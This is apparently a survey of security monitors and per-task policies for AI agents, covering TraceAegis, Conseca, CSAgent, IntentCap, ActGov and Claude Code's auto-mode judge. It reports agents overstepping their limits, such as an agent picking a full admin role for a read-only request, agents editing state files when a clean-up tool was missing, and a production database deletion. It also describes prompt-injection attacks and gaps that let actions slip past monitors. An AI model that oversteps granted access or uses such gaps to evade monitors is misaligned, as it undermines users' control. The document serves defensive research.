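Liu and colleagues tested the method on the clinic agent and on a procurement agent for a car manufacturer, which routes purchase requests by category, budget and purchasing method. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. In half of the abnormal traces, the sequence of calls was new and malicious. For example, a user might tell the clinic agent to search the disk for sensitive files, or a tool's reply might contain a planted command. In the other half, the sequence was familiar but the content was wrong. The clinic's system might recommend psychiatry for back pain, or the procurement agent might send a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, to the equipment division.

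TraceAegis was tested with five language models, and each version was compared with the same model judging traces without the mined rules. The table gives percentages for precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of abnormal traces caught), first for the model alone and then with TraceAegis.

| Model | Clinic: precision | Clinic: recall | Procurement: precision | Procurement: recall |
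|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 59.2 → 72.2 | 76.0 → 93.3 | 98.1 → 76.7 | 34.7 → 71.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.5 → 92.7 | 77.7 → 97.0 | 95.5 → 94.0 | 49.0 → 93.3 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 78.8 → 85.7 | 58.3 → 94.0 | 89.3 → 98.9 | 39.0 → 86.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.5 → 91.8 | 81.8 → 96.7 | 96.6 → 88.3 | 75.3 → 93.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.0 → 96.7 | 77.7 → 96.3 | 95.0 → 93.0 | 75.7 → 93.3 |

Recall rose in all ten comparisons, often by a lot. Precision fell in five, and by more than 20 points with Gemma on procurement. These models are old, and a current one might do much better without any rules.

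On procurement, TraceAegis caught all 150 of the new sequences whichever model it used, which suggests that the lookup detected them and the model hardly mattered. Familiar sequences with the wrong content were harder, and it caught between 64 and 130 of those 150. GPT-OSS-120B caught only 13 of them by itself but 130 with the mined rules, which is probably the best single piece of evidence for the approach. The traces provide information that a general model lacks about how this company sorts its purchases.

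Liu and colleagues also tested the system with parts of it switched off, using the clinic agent and the two best models. Here they measured accuracy, the share of all test traces that the monitor classified correctly.

| Version | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| TraceAegis without levels | 42.0% | 70.8% |
| TraceAegis without preconditions | 88.8% | 90.7% |
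| Full TraceAegis | 94.7% | 96.5% |

When the traces were not split by level, the mined rules made the monitor worse overall. The model had to summarise whole visits, and in one case it combined gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single rule that omitted some symptoms and left the oncology visit out of its last condition. A company that only gave its logs to a language model and asked for rules could end up with a worse monitor than if it had used no rules.

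Judging from the precision figures, the test included about 300 normal traces for each agent, so half of the test traces were abnormal. With DeepSeek-V3, about 10 of the 300 normal clinic runs raised an alarm, a false positive rate of 3.3%, as did about 21 of the normal procurement runs, a rate of 7%. If only one clinic run in a hundred were abnormal, which is still a lot for a working clinic, a false positive rate of 3.3% would make about three-quarters of the alarms false.

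### The company trial

Liu and colleagues then tried TraceAegis on a technology company's production system for finding security flaws in code. Its agent collects context, prepares it, retrieves and analyses code, verifies the findings by running the code, and writes a report. A red team, which attacks a system to test it, hid a payload in a configuration file in a public code repository. When the agent fetched the file, the payload made it write the report before the verification step, so the report was incomplete or corrupted. Another attack replaced an ordinary link to code with a script that opened an outside connection.

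TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences (94.3%). It also picked out 14 plainly malicious instructions among 1,087 tool responses. Liu and colleagues say that the altered sequences contained no overtly malicious text, so a filter that read one step at a time would have struggled to detect them. This supports learning the order of steps from past runs, though the red team targeted exactly what the method measures. Liu and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the method raised on the agent's ordinary work, so we can't tell from this trial how much extra work it would create for the people who answer the alarms.

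### Other detectors that learn from traces

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agents' logs, nine of which detect abnormal runs. It classes six of the nine as "contextual" monitors, in which a language model checks the trace against the task or a set of safety requirements. The other three use "execution signals", which are measurable features such as order, timing and the flow of data between tools. Two of these three learn what is normal from earlier runs, and the third looks for a fixed pattern, an agent stuck in a loop.

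TraceAegis is not among the 90. Its check on order would fit with the execution signals. Its check on meaning is closer to the contextual monitors, but it compares a run with earlier runs rather than with the current task.

*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the two approaches that learn from earlier runs. Its detectors look for accidental failures rather than attacks, such as an agent drifting off its task or leaving details out of its answer. They turn each run into a set of features and return a verdict, but they don't produce a readable rule that an engineer could correct. A method trained on labelled failures reached an accuracy of up to 98%, and one that draws a boundary around normal examples reached 96%. Examples of failure therefore added little on this data, which is good news for anyone who has plenty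 of normal traces and few bad ones.

A detector can also learn from errors that researchers plant. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, built a set of more than 60,000 traces, half of them with a planted error, and trained a small language model on most of the traces. The model identifies the first wrong step so that the agent can go back and retry from there. But its input includes the agent's written reasoning as well as its tool calls, and a gateway log doesn't contain the reasoning.

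Sequeira and Iqbal's Agent-Sentry records where each value in a tool call came from, which TraceAegis does not. The source might be the user's prompt, trusted data such as the user's contacts, or untrusted data such as an incoming email. In one of their examples, the agent receives an injected instruction to email a colleague whom the user sometimes writes to. A list of approved addresses must either allow both the user's messages to that colleague and the injected one, or block both. Agent-Sentry can treat the address as suspect when it came from retrieved material, and pass the action to a judge model that reads the user's request.

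Agent-Sentry learns from normal runs and labelled attacks. In tests on seven agents, it allowed 96.4% of normal runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. Progent, which enforces written policies, blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of normal runs, which supports the complaint that written rules fit real work badly. However, Sequeira and Iqbal built that test set themselves. It extends an older public set of tasks, on which Progent allowed 93.7% of normal runs. Agent-Sentry, trained on some of those older tasks and tested on the rest, allowed 69.1% or 87.1%, depending on the version. The older set has only 126 normal runs, too few to train on properly, so neither comparison settles which system handles normal runs better.

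With a carefully tuned prompt, the judge model alone also did well on the newer test set, allowing 98.0% of normal runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks. With a plain prompt, these figures fell to 82.0% and 75.5%. So when the prompt is good, the learned rules mainly save time. The full system adds 0.07 seconds to an average run, compared with 2.4 seconds if the judge reads every action.

### When the past is a poor guide

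Both agents that Liu and colleagues built have narrow workflows. The clinic agent follows a fixed sequence by design, and the procurement agent works down a tree of departments. The company's agent also follows a fixed pattern, with some freedom over which context it collects. These are fair tests of the claim that agents in fixed jobs have learnable rules, but they give little evidence about a coding agent whose tasks change from hour to hour.

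Even an agent with a fixed job gets new requests. When Sequeira and Iqbal trained Agent-Sentry on their own test set and ran it on the older tasks, the share of normal runs it allowed fell from 96.4% to 64.4%. Some of those tasks used tools in new sequences. Many also told the agent to take every important value from a file, as in "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill", which looked like an injection to the learned classifier. Sequeira and Iqbal consider such prompts unrealistic because a user would normally name the recipient or the account. They may be right, but people do ask assistants to pay the bill in an attachment.

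An agent's job can stay the same while its underlying language model changes. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) trained each detector on traces from one of six language models and tested it on traces from all six. Accuracy fell from 92.7% on the model used for training to 49.2% on the others, mostly because the models differ in timing. Telling the detector which model was running raised accuracy to 90.6% across all six. This fix is simple, but it needs traces from each model, and a company that switches its agent to a new model has none from that model on the first day.

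Improper behaviour in the training traces is a harder problem. Liu and colleagues state that, in their method, new traces can add or confirm relations between tools but never invalidate one. If the agent has been doing something improper all along, the library will contain that sequence and the check on order will pass it. The merging step may discard a rare bad precondition as an outlier, but it would keep a common one. Someone therefore has to confirm that the training traces show proper behaviour, which brings back some of the manual work the method was meant to avoid.

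A single normal run can also weaken a rule. In the company's system, verification by running the code is optional. If one normal trace skips it and goes straight from code analysis to the report, the report tool's earliest position matches the verification tool's, so the algorithm puts both on one level and treats their order as irrelevant. The red team's altered run, with the report before the verification, would then split into two familiar units and pass the order check. In the plant example, one bearing test only slightly lowered the rule's confidence, and the engineer could choose to keep the rule. TraceAegis has no confidence value for order, so one exception can remove an ordering rule no matter how many other runs support it.

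Other designs can revise what they have learned. One version of Agent-Sentry treats a pattern as safe only if it has appeared in normal runs and never in an attack, so a single labelled attack with the same pattern makes it doubtful. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) draws rules from 347 traces of a working agent and adjusts their thresholds according to whether later tasks succeed. The first design needs examples of attacks and the second needs a record of outcomes, while TraceAegis needs neither. Task success is also an imperfect sign that an agent acted properly, since it may complete a task by getting around a paywall.

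Gateway logs are easy to collect partly because they omit so much. Wang and colleagues found that agents' logs usually record inputs and results but much less often the permissions behind an action, and that logs taken at the boundary carry less context than those from inside the agent. Mining can't recover permissions that weren't logged. The clinic agent's log happens to contain the reason for each referral, because the patient's symptoms are an input to one of its tools. In the branch deletion case, a gateway would have recorded the agent's commands but not the user's request.

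## The case for writing a specification for each task

Other researchers start from the user's request rather than past runs. They argue that an agent's proper permissions depend on its current task. An agent may delete emails while clearing out an inbox but not while summarising one, so no permanent rule about deletion suits both jobs. A program should therefore write a new policy for each request. Ordinary code should check every tool call against that policy, because a planted email can mislead a language model but can't change how code compares two addresses.

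This is a kind of specification-based detection, with the user's request taking the place of the device manuals that Caselli and colleagues used.

### Replaying a hospital's records

An early form of the idea comes from hospitals. Data protection law generally lets a hospital use a patient's data only for the purpose it collected them for. Software often enforces this by requiring whoever opens a record to enter a reason, but it doesn't check that the reason is true. Checking the reasons by hand is impractical in a large hospital. Staff at Geneva's university hospitals, for example, open more than 20,000 records a day.

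Petković, Prandi and Zannone (2011), in *Purpose Control*, describe Bob, a cardiologist recruiting patients for a clinical trial. If he gives the trial as his reason for opening records, the software shows him only patients who have agreed to research. He gives "treatment" instead and sees everyone, including Jane, who has not agreed. The log entry looks normal on its own, because cardiologists open records for treatment all the time.

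Petković and colleagues check each log entry against the hospital's own diagram of how treatment proceeds. In the diagram, a general practitioner (GP) examines the patient and may refer her to a cardiologist, who may order scans, makes a diagnosis and reports back to the GP. Each entry gives the user, role, action, record, task and time, and a case number that ties it to one course of treatment. A program replays all the entries for a case through the diagram in order, keeping a list of every position the process could have reached. It accepts an entry that belongs to a task already under way, or to one that can come next from at least one of those positions. Otherwise, it reports an infringement.

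Bob opened Jane's record for the same stated task under two case numbers. The first case has 16 entries over about five weeks, from the GP's examination through a scan to Jane's discharge, and it replays without a problem. The second has only one entry, made by Bob, and fails immediately because treatment has to begin with the GP.

Bob could try to fake a whole course of treatment, but he would need colleagues to add their steps. He could also attach his visit to Jane's real case, but this would work only while her treatment was at his part of the diagram.

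Petković and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the method. A phone call between two doctors leaves no entry, and in an emergency a doctor may be right to depart from the diagram. The method also detects misuse only after someone has opened the record. A more basic difficulty for AI agents is that the user supplies no diagram. The hospital draws its treatment diagram once and uses it for thousands of patients, while a user who wants old branches cleaned up gives the agent only one sentence.

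### Conseca: a policy for one request

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, suggest that a language model could turn that sentence into a policy. They write that a personal security expert would ideally write the policy for every request, and that a model is the next best option. Their system is called Conseca.

Before anyone uses the agent, its developer decides which information an attacker is unlikely to control. In the prototype, this trusted context consisted of email addresses and categories, the names of files and folders, the username, and the date and time. (Trusting file names is a little bold, because someone who sends an attachment can choose its name.)

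A policy model receives each request along with the trusted context, the tools' documentation and a few sample policies, but not the text of any email or file. It then writes a policy that sets out, for each tool, whether the agent may use it, what the arguments must look like, and a reason in plain English. The developer can have the user approve the policy before work starts.

The agent then begins the task. It reads emails and files, so a planted instruction can still change what it tries to do. But each time it proposes a tool call, ordinary code checks the call against the policy. If the call passes, the tool runs and the result goes to the agent but not to the policy model. If the call fails the check, the agent receives the reason and can try something else, until the prototype gives up after ten failures.

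Here is the policy that Conseca wrote for a user called Alice, who asked it to "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent":

| Tool | Allowed? | Conditions | Reason, in short |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | Yes | Sender matches `alice`; recipient matches `.*@work\.com`; subject matches `.*urgent.*` | The task needs urgent replies from Alice to people on her work email list |
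| `delete_email` | No | None | The task doesn't involve deleting emails |

This is a sensible first draft, and the ban on deletion is clearly right, but the conditions don't quite match the reasons. As printed, the check looks for each pattern anywhere in the text, so it would accept bob@work.com.example.net, which is outside the company. It would also reject a reply with the subject "URGENT: server down", because the pattern is in lower case. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, "perhaps automated", to confirm that the conditions match the reasons.

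A second policy, from Tsai and Bagdasarian's conference talk, is too broad. The user wants emails about urgent vulnerabilities forwarded to the engineer on call. The policy allows forwarding to anyone at work.com, apparently because the trusted context contains addresses but no on-call roster. With the roster, the model could have limited forwarding to one engineer. Plant operators also need a roster to judge whether a login at three in the morning is legitimate.

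Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 email and file tasks, running each five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. They compared Conseca with no policy and with two fixed policies, one that allowed everything except deletion and one that blocked every change.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked the unsuitable forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, permissive | 12.2 | No |
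| Fixed, restrictive | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column refers to an email planted in the inbox with a request to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. Conseca therefore permitted or refused the same action depending on the user's request, as intended. However, the test used only one planted email, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary. The agent completed fewer tasks with Conseca because some policies blocked useful steps, such as creating an empty file to hold a summary. A current agent would probably find another way to do that.

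### CSAgent: policies prepared in advance

Writing a policy during the run takes time, and the model may write a different one each time. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write policies for the same functions several times, using settings meant to minimise randomness. The policies' average similarity was 0.76, where 1 means identical. They were more alike in structure (0.91) than in meaning (0.60).

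Their system, CSAgent, therefore moves the writing to the period when developers build an application. A model goes through the application's functions, predicts why a user might want each one, and writes a separate policy for each predicted intent. Developers can then correct the policies, and every user gets the same ones. For deleting a file, the intents and conditions include:

- clearing temporary files: the file must be in a temporary folder and old enough;
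- removing a particular file: the user must have mentioned it, and the system must not depend on it;
- tidying up in bulk: the files must be confirmed duplicates or out of date, and a recent backup must exist.

Like the process phase in a water plant, the intent determines which rule applies to an otherwise identical action. During a run, a language model chooses the intent that best fits the request, and ordinary code checks the conditions. If no intent fits, CSAgent prompts the user or has the agent plan again.

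On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, CSAgent cut the share of successful attacks from 47.18% to 1.97%. It also cut the share of proper tasks that the agent finished while under attack, from 53.75% to 35.48%. Gong and colleagues explain that many of these tasks depend on emails and web pages, which they had marked as untrusted, and that they ended a task at the first failed check, where a real system would ask the user. They also built a rival system that writes and checks a policy before every action. It let through 4.82% of attacks and completed 33.21% of tasks.

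The other two tests, on command-line and Android agents, paired a request with an action that didn't fit it. These tests are closer to the branch deletion case than planted instructions are, because no attacker's text explains why the action departs from the request. CSAgent wrongly allowed 0.11% and 1.21% of these actions, respectively. After one round of policy revision it blocked them all, but a policy revised in response to its failures should pass the same test. Task completion without attacks fell by an average of 9.33% across all three benchmarks.

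Gong and colleagues report that 99.36% of attacks were blocked overall. This comes from the geometric mean of the three failure rates, which is pulled down by the very low command-line rate. An ordinary average would give about 98.9%.

### IntentCap: who may fill in each field

An agent can use a permitted tool for a permitted purpose and still send the result to the wrong place. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and post them as an issue in a named repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Hidden text in one PDF names a different repository. The tool is right and the destination looks legitimate, so a list of allowed tools or banned sites wouldn't prevent the error. The same error could happen without an attacker if the agent mistook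 a table heading for the repository's name.

Their system, IntentCap, gives each source of information its own fields to fill in:

| Source | What it may supply | In the PDF task |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Goal, chosen objects, destinations and approvals | The two PDFs and the repository's name |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure | Extract, save, then report |
| Tool description | The form of the call and the credentials it uses | The format for creating an issue |
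| Results during the run | Observed values | The tables, and perhaps the text of the issue |

A language model combines these into a "lease", a short-lived permission for one operation. In this example, the lease lets the agent create one issue and expires after use. The lease must point to the words in the user's request that name the repository. The request doesn't name the attacker's repository, so the checking code blocks the call before it runs.

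A lease can also only narrow what the user authorised. It may cover fewer files or a shorter period than the request allows, but it can't add a destination. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, the second agent gets even less authority. So even if the model that proposes leases is wrong or under an attacker's control, it can't widen the user's permissions.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. It covered all 3,813 proper reference actions and passed 2,554 of 2,556 further checks. When they merged the four sources into one trusted pool, the checker accepted 3,593 (94%) of the 3,823 events it should have refused. This is strong evidence that where a value comes from matters, at least in attacks of this kind.

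It doesn't measure task completion, because no agent had to finish a job under these restrictions. Zheng and colleagues also leave to future work how often attacks would succeed against an agent running from start to finish, and how the system would perform against attackers who adapt to it. Real requests may also fit the scheme less neatly. If a user says "the usual repository", the checker has no name to copy. Pasting in a colleague's message that contains the name may not help, since the prototype refuses to take destinations from text of uncertain origin.

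### ActGov: checking the policy with a theorem prover

If a model writes the policy, another program can search it for loopholes. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with Z3, a solver that determines whether any set of values can satisfy a logical formula. It describes every tool call by a fixed set of records, each with a limited number of possible values. One record might show whether the call sends data out, and another where the recipient's address came from.

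A language model proposes rules based on the tools' documentation, examples of proper tasks and past failures. Z3 then looks for a case that the policy permits but a safety requirement forbids:

there is a record r and a verdict v such that r is possible ∧ the policy gives v for r ∧ (r, v) breaks the requirement

Suppose there are only three records: whether the call sends data out (yes or no), the origin of the address (the user, the company directory or outside text), and whether the user has approved the call (yes or no). That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. A draft policy allows any outgoing call that the user has approved, while a requirement forbids sending data to an address taken from outside text. Z3 would return the combination "outgoing, outside text, approved". The model then revises the rules, and this repeats until Z3 finds no such case. A person could check 12 combinations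 by hand, but each new record multiplies the number.

In the main tests, people also reviewed the rules before Zhang and colleagues froze them. For each new task, a separate layer of the policy limits the agent to the tools and resources the request needs. Ordinary code produces the verdicts during a run, but a language model fills in some of the records, such as where an argument came from.

The table gives results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark in which legitimate tasks often depend on instructions from third parties. Progent enforces privileges for each tool, DRIFT validates the agent's steps as they happen, and CaMeL and ACE restrict the agent to a plan or data flow that outside text cannot alter.

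| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 87.8% | 8.6% | 76.7% |
| ActGov | 0.0% | 75.5% | 0.7% | 60.0% |
| Progent | 0.8% | 81.6% | 1.4% | 21.7% |
| DRIFT | 6.3% | 79.6% | 3.9% | 30.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 20.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ACE | 0.0% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

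Task completion here is measured on runs without attacks. ActGov does much better than the other defences on AgentDyn, while Progent completes slightly more of the older tasks. The agent resisted more than 90% of the attacks without any defence (first row), so a defence has fewer attacks left to prevent, and the tasks it leaves unfinished matter more.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks like those in AgentDyn and 10 of them contain an attack. On these figures, ActGov would prevent about 0.8 successful attacks and leave about 167 more tasks unfinished. It would be worth using only if one successful attack did more harm than roughly 200 unfinished tasks. That may well be true for an agent that moves money, but probably isn't for one that sorts holiday photographs.

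The policies also work poorly on tasks they weren't developed for. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to the tasks in AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. The better figure of 60% may be somewhat too high. AgentDyn has 60 user tasks, and the scores are consistent with testing on all of them, so the developers had probably already seen many of the same tasks paired with other attacks.

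### Enforcing a policy and getting it right

A policy can fail because the code applies it wrongly or because it doesn't express what the user wants. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old branches but means only the local ones. The policy might correctly forbid deleting remote branches, while the code that enforces it only checks whether the command contains the word "remote". The code would then allow `git push origin --delete old-feature`, which deletes a remote branch without using that word. Or the policy might allow the agent to delete any branch that nobody has changed for 90 days. The agent could then delete remote branches even if the code applied the policy correctly.

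Tests and proofs are good at finding errors of enforcement, but they can't find mismatches between the policy and what the user meant unless someone has already written that meaning down. Gong and colleagues prove a theorem that CSAgent never carries out an unsafe operation. But for the functions that need a policy, they define "safe" as meeting the policy's conditions, so the theorem shows only that the checker follows the policy. They acknowledge that completely correct policies are unrealistic. Similarly, Z3's guarantee in ActGov covers only the requirements that people gave the solver, and it assumes that the records describe the call correctly. If a language model marks an attacker's address as coming from the user, even a perfect policy will return the wrong verdict.

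Attack benchmarks don't measure this second kind of error well either. An attacker usually wants something that no sensible reading of the request would permit, so even a rough policy can block it. But whether an overeager agent's action is permitted depends on how you read the request.

Sometimes more context would be enough. For "cancel my job", the developer could add the cluster's record of who owns each job to the trusted context, and the policy could then require the owner to be the current user. But only the user can say whether "old branches" included the remote ones, and she may not have thought about it.

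### Nobody can list every permission in advance

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, object mainly that a user can't "fully pre-specify every permission" before a task begins, because new goals come up during the work and conditions change. A request such as "fix this bug" gives almost no information about which files the agent may alter. A better model wouldn't remove the problem, because the information isn't in the request.

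Wang and colleagues also surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let people set the agent's scope, 15 asked for approval during the run, and 14 let people write policies. None used a model to infer the user's intent and check actions against it. They take this as evidence that companies have learned to rely on people, but it may equally mean that a permission box is easier to build. The survey covers only what the companies have made public.

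One reply is to let users set the scope directly. A rule that permits reading anything in the project folder is quick to write, and code can apply it without interpretation. Users need to foresee only the outer limits, not each step. But the limits tend to grow. People click "always allow" to get on with their work, and only two of the products offered any way to narrow the scope again. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a setting that gave the agent write access to live data during development work. They want systems to warn users when permissions have accumulated and to let them tighten the limits during a task.

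IntentCap narrows the permissions step by step, so the agent never receives the user's broad authority all at once. This handles unforeseen steps fairly well, since the agent can get each lease when it needs it. It doesn't help with an unforeseen destination, because a lease can't add a destination.

The remaining option is to ask the user when the policy doesn't cover an action, as CSAgent does when no predicted intent fits. Only the user knows the answer, but a job such as reorganising a program's login code can produce dozens of approval requests, and people soon stop reading them. Wang and colleagues propose approving low-risk actions automatically and asking more of the questions at the start, while the user is still thinking about the task. In Anthropic's example, "Do you want to delete the remote branches too?" would have been enough. They also suggest that users edit a policy drafted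 by a model, which is easier than writing one. Users still need to read such drafts carefully, because Wang and colleagues report that the rules generated by AgentSpec had a recall of only 70.96%, which means nearly three in ten of the necessary constraints were missing.

None of these replies deals fully with a task whose content arrives during the run. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who tells the agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email. Conseca's policy model can't read the email, so it has to predict what the manager might ask for. If it could read the email, anyone able to send a convincing imitation could influence the policy. AgentDyn contains many tasks of this sort. With Progent, the agent's permissions had to be set before it read such content, and its completion rate fell from 81.6% on AgentDojo to 21.7% on AgentDyn. The undefended agent's rate fell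 only from 87.8% to 76.7%.

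## The case for a model that judges actions against the user's request

Anyone who writes a policy before the task starts has to anticipate what the agent will need to do. Some developers avoid this by having a second language model, the judge model, rule on each action the agent proposes. They argue that people state an agent's scope in ordinary language, often vaguely, and that it takes a model to work out what a phrase such as "old branches" covers. A request also leaves out facts that everyone in the company knows, such as which servers are live and which storage belongs to the team. A short description of the environment gives the judge those facts.

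Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The model judging Claude's actions compared the role with the request and blocked it. Nobody had needed to foresee the mistake.

That judge is part of auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users previously had to approve actions by hand, confine the agent to a sandbox (an isolated environment) that needed new configuration for each new capability, or turn off the approval prompts. Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with the judge, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic conceded in the launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the judge may still allow risky actions when the user's intent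 is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the environment. Most of auto mode's design is meant to address those two weaknesses.

### Which actions reach the judge

The judge doesn't review everything. As Anthropic explains in its documentation, Claude Code takes each action through a fixed order of checks and stops at the first that applies:

1. Permission rules, which are patterns that the user or the organisation has set. A deny rule blocks a matching action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run.
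2. Automatic approval for reading and searching, and for editing files inside the project's folder, apart from some protected files.
3. The judge, which reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of subagents (further agents that take on part of the job).

Many users have written allow rules to avoid permission prompts, such as one that approves every Python command. Auto mode suspends rules this broad because the agent could use them to run any code without review. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in force. They can still let through a destructive argument that the user didn't foresee, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the judge, which adds a delay each time.

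File edits skip the judge because they make up so much of routine coding, and the user can review them later through version control. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this exemption. They gave auto mode 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about running servers and software, and examined the 253 resulting actions that changed something. The judge never reviewed 36.8% of these actions, because they were edits inside the project. For example, when the command-line tool for a clean-up job was missing, agents edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had much the same effect as running the command. These requests were a stress test, so the share may differ in ordinary work, but edits inside the project skip the judge however clear or ambiguous the request is.

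In Anthropic's original design, the judge works in two passes. The first pass produces a single token, yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, as it is for most actions, the action runs. If it is yes, the model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before giving a final verdict. Only the last instruction differs between the passes, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first. The second pass removes most of the false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first pass caught.

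Anthropic's judge first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, by September 2026 the judge in most sessions had stopped writing explanations and instead scored each action on an internal severity scale.

### "Clean up the repo" and "force-push this branch"

The judge's instructions include a strict rule about consent: "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized" until the user says otherwise. An action can be related to the user's goal and still be unauthorised. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorise a fix.

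The instructions also direct the judge to consider what an action does, whatever its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge evaluates the contents of the script. If the agent joins several commands together, the judge treats them as one action. It then applies four kinds of rule in order:

| Rule | What it covers | Example | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Boundaries that hold whatever the user wants | Sending private code or secrets to an outside service | Nothing within auto mode |
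| Soft block | Destructive or risky actions that a user might want | Force-pushing, deleting remote branches | An exception or explicit intent |
| Exception | Harmless actions that a soft block would otherwise catch | Installing packages that the project already lists | A hard block |
| Explicit intent | An action that the user's message describes exactly | "Force-push this branch" | A hard block |

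Suppose a user asks Claude to "clean up the repo", the repository that holds a project's files and their history. Claude finds the history untidy, rewrites it on the user's machine and proposes a force-push. This would replace the server's version of a branch with the local one, and could erase work that colleagues had added in the meantime.

A force-push is neither a read nor a file edit, so it goes to the judge unless a permission rule covers it. No hard block applies if the branch contains no secrets and the server belongs to the team, but force-pushing is on the list of soft blocks. Auto mode allows ordinary pushes to the project's own repository by default, but not forced ones, so only explicit intent can lift the block. For this soft block, the user must name "the destructive operation and its target", and a user who asked Claude to "clean up the repo" has named neither. The judge blocks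 the push, and Claude has to find another way or ask.

If the user writes "force-push this branch", the judge reaches the same soft block, but the message names both the operation and the target, so the push goes ahead. "You can force-push" wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't say which branch. The approval normally covers one action, and a later force-push needs new approval unless the user has given standing permission. Even the clear request takes some interpretation. If the command names a branch called `payments`, the judge may have to infer from earlier commands whether the user meant that branch by "this".

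The same soft block covers deleting remote branches, so "clean up old branches" fails for the same reason. "Cancel my job" falls under a different block, which applies to changes on a shared cluster that reach beyond the resource the user named. Jobs that Claude created earlier in the session are exempt, because the judge can find the command that created them in the trace. If the user started the job herself, the trace doesn't contain that command, so she has to name the job.

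Users can also add restrictions as they go. If a user says "don't push until I review", the judge blocks pushes that it would normally allow, and Claude can't lift the restriction by deciding that the review has happened. But the judge rereads the restriction from the conversation at every check, so the restriction is lost if Claude Code drops the message when shortening a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

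The judge doesn't always apply the rule about consent in its prompt. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

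The rule also seems to matter mainly when an action falls under one of the listed blocks. Claude chooses which tests to run and which files to read without the user naming them, and an agent that couldn't do so would be of little use. Much of the protection therefore depends on the list of blocks. The list is long, but it doesn't cover whether the text an agent types into a web form is true, so the false police tip might well have passed.

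### Describing the environment in prose

If nobody configures anything, the judge trusts only the project in which the session began and the servers already linked to that project. It treats every other destination as external. This is safe for a stranger's laptop but awkward in a company, where engineers constantly push to other repositories and write to shared storage. An operator can widen the boundary with entries of three kinds:

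- Context entries describe the company, its cloud providers and what it mainly uses Claude Code for.
- Trust entries name the repositories, internal domains, storage and package registries that count as inside the company.
- Sensitivity entries name the places that hold personal or confidential data, the people who may receive it, and the machines that count as production, meaning the live systems that customers depend on.

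The sensitivity entries have defaults that protect the company even when nobody has filled them in. For example, the judge treats any machine whose name contains `prod` or `production` as a live system unless told otherwise, so the agent needs explicit approval to open a shell there.

The entries are ordinary sentences, and Anthropic advises writing them the way you would describe the infrastructure to a new engineer. A permission rule matches the text of a command. A rule that requires approval for any command beginning with `git push` misses `git -C folder push`, which does the same thing. A model that can interpret git commands should recognise both as pushes.

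Like a plant document, an entry can include a reason. One sample exception in *Configure auto mode* lets the agent deploy software to a test area because "staging is isolated from production and resets nightly". If the agent were about to connect that test area to a live database, a good judge could detect that the reason would no longer hold.

The judge may interpret rules written in prose differently from how the operator meant them, and no solver can search those rules for loopholes as Z3 does for ActGov's policies. Claude Code includes a command that has a model review custom entries and point out ambiguous ones, which helps but can't prove that the entries are free of ambiguity or loopholes.

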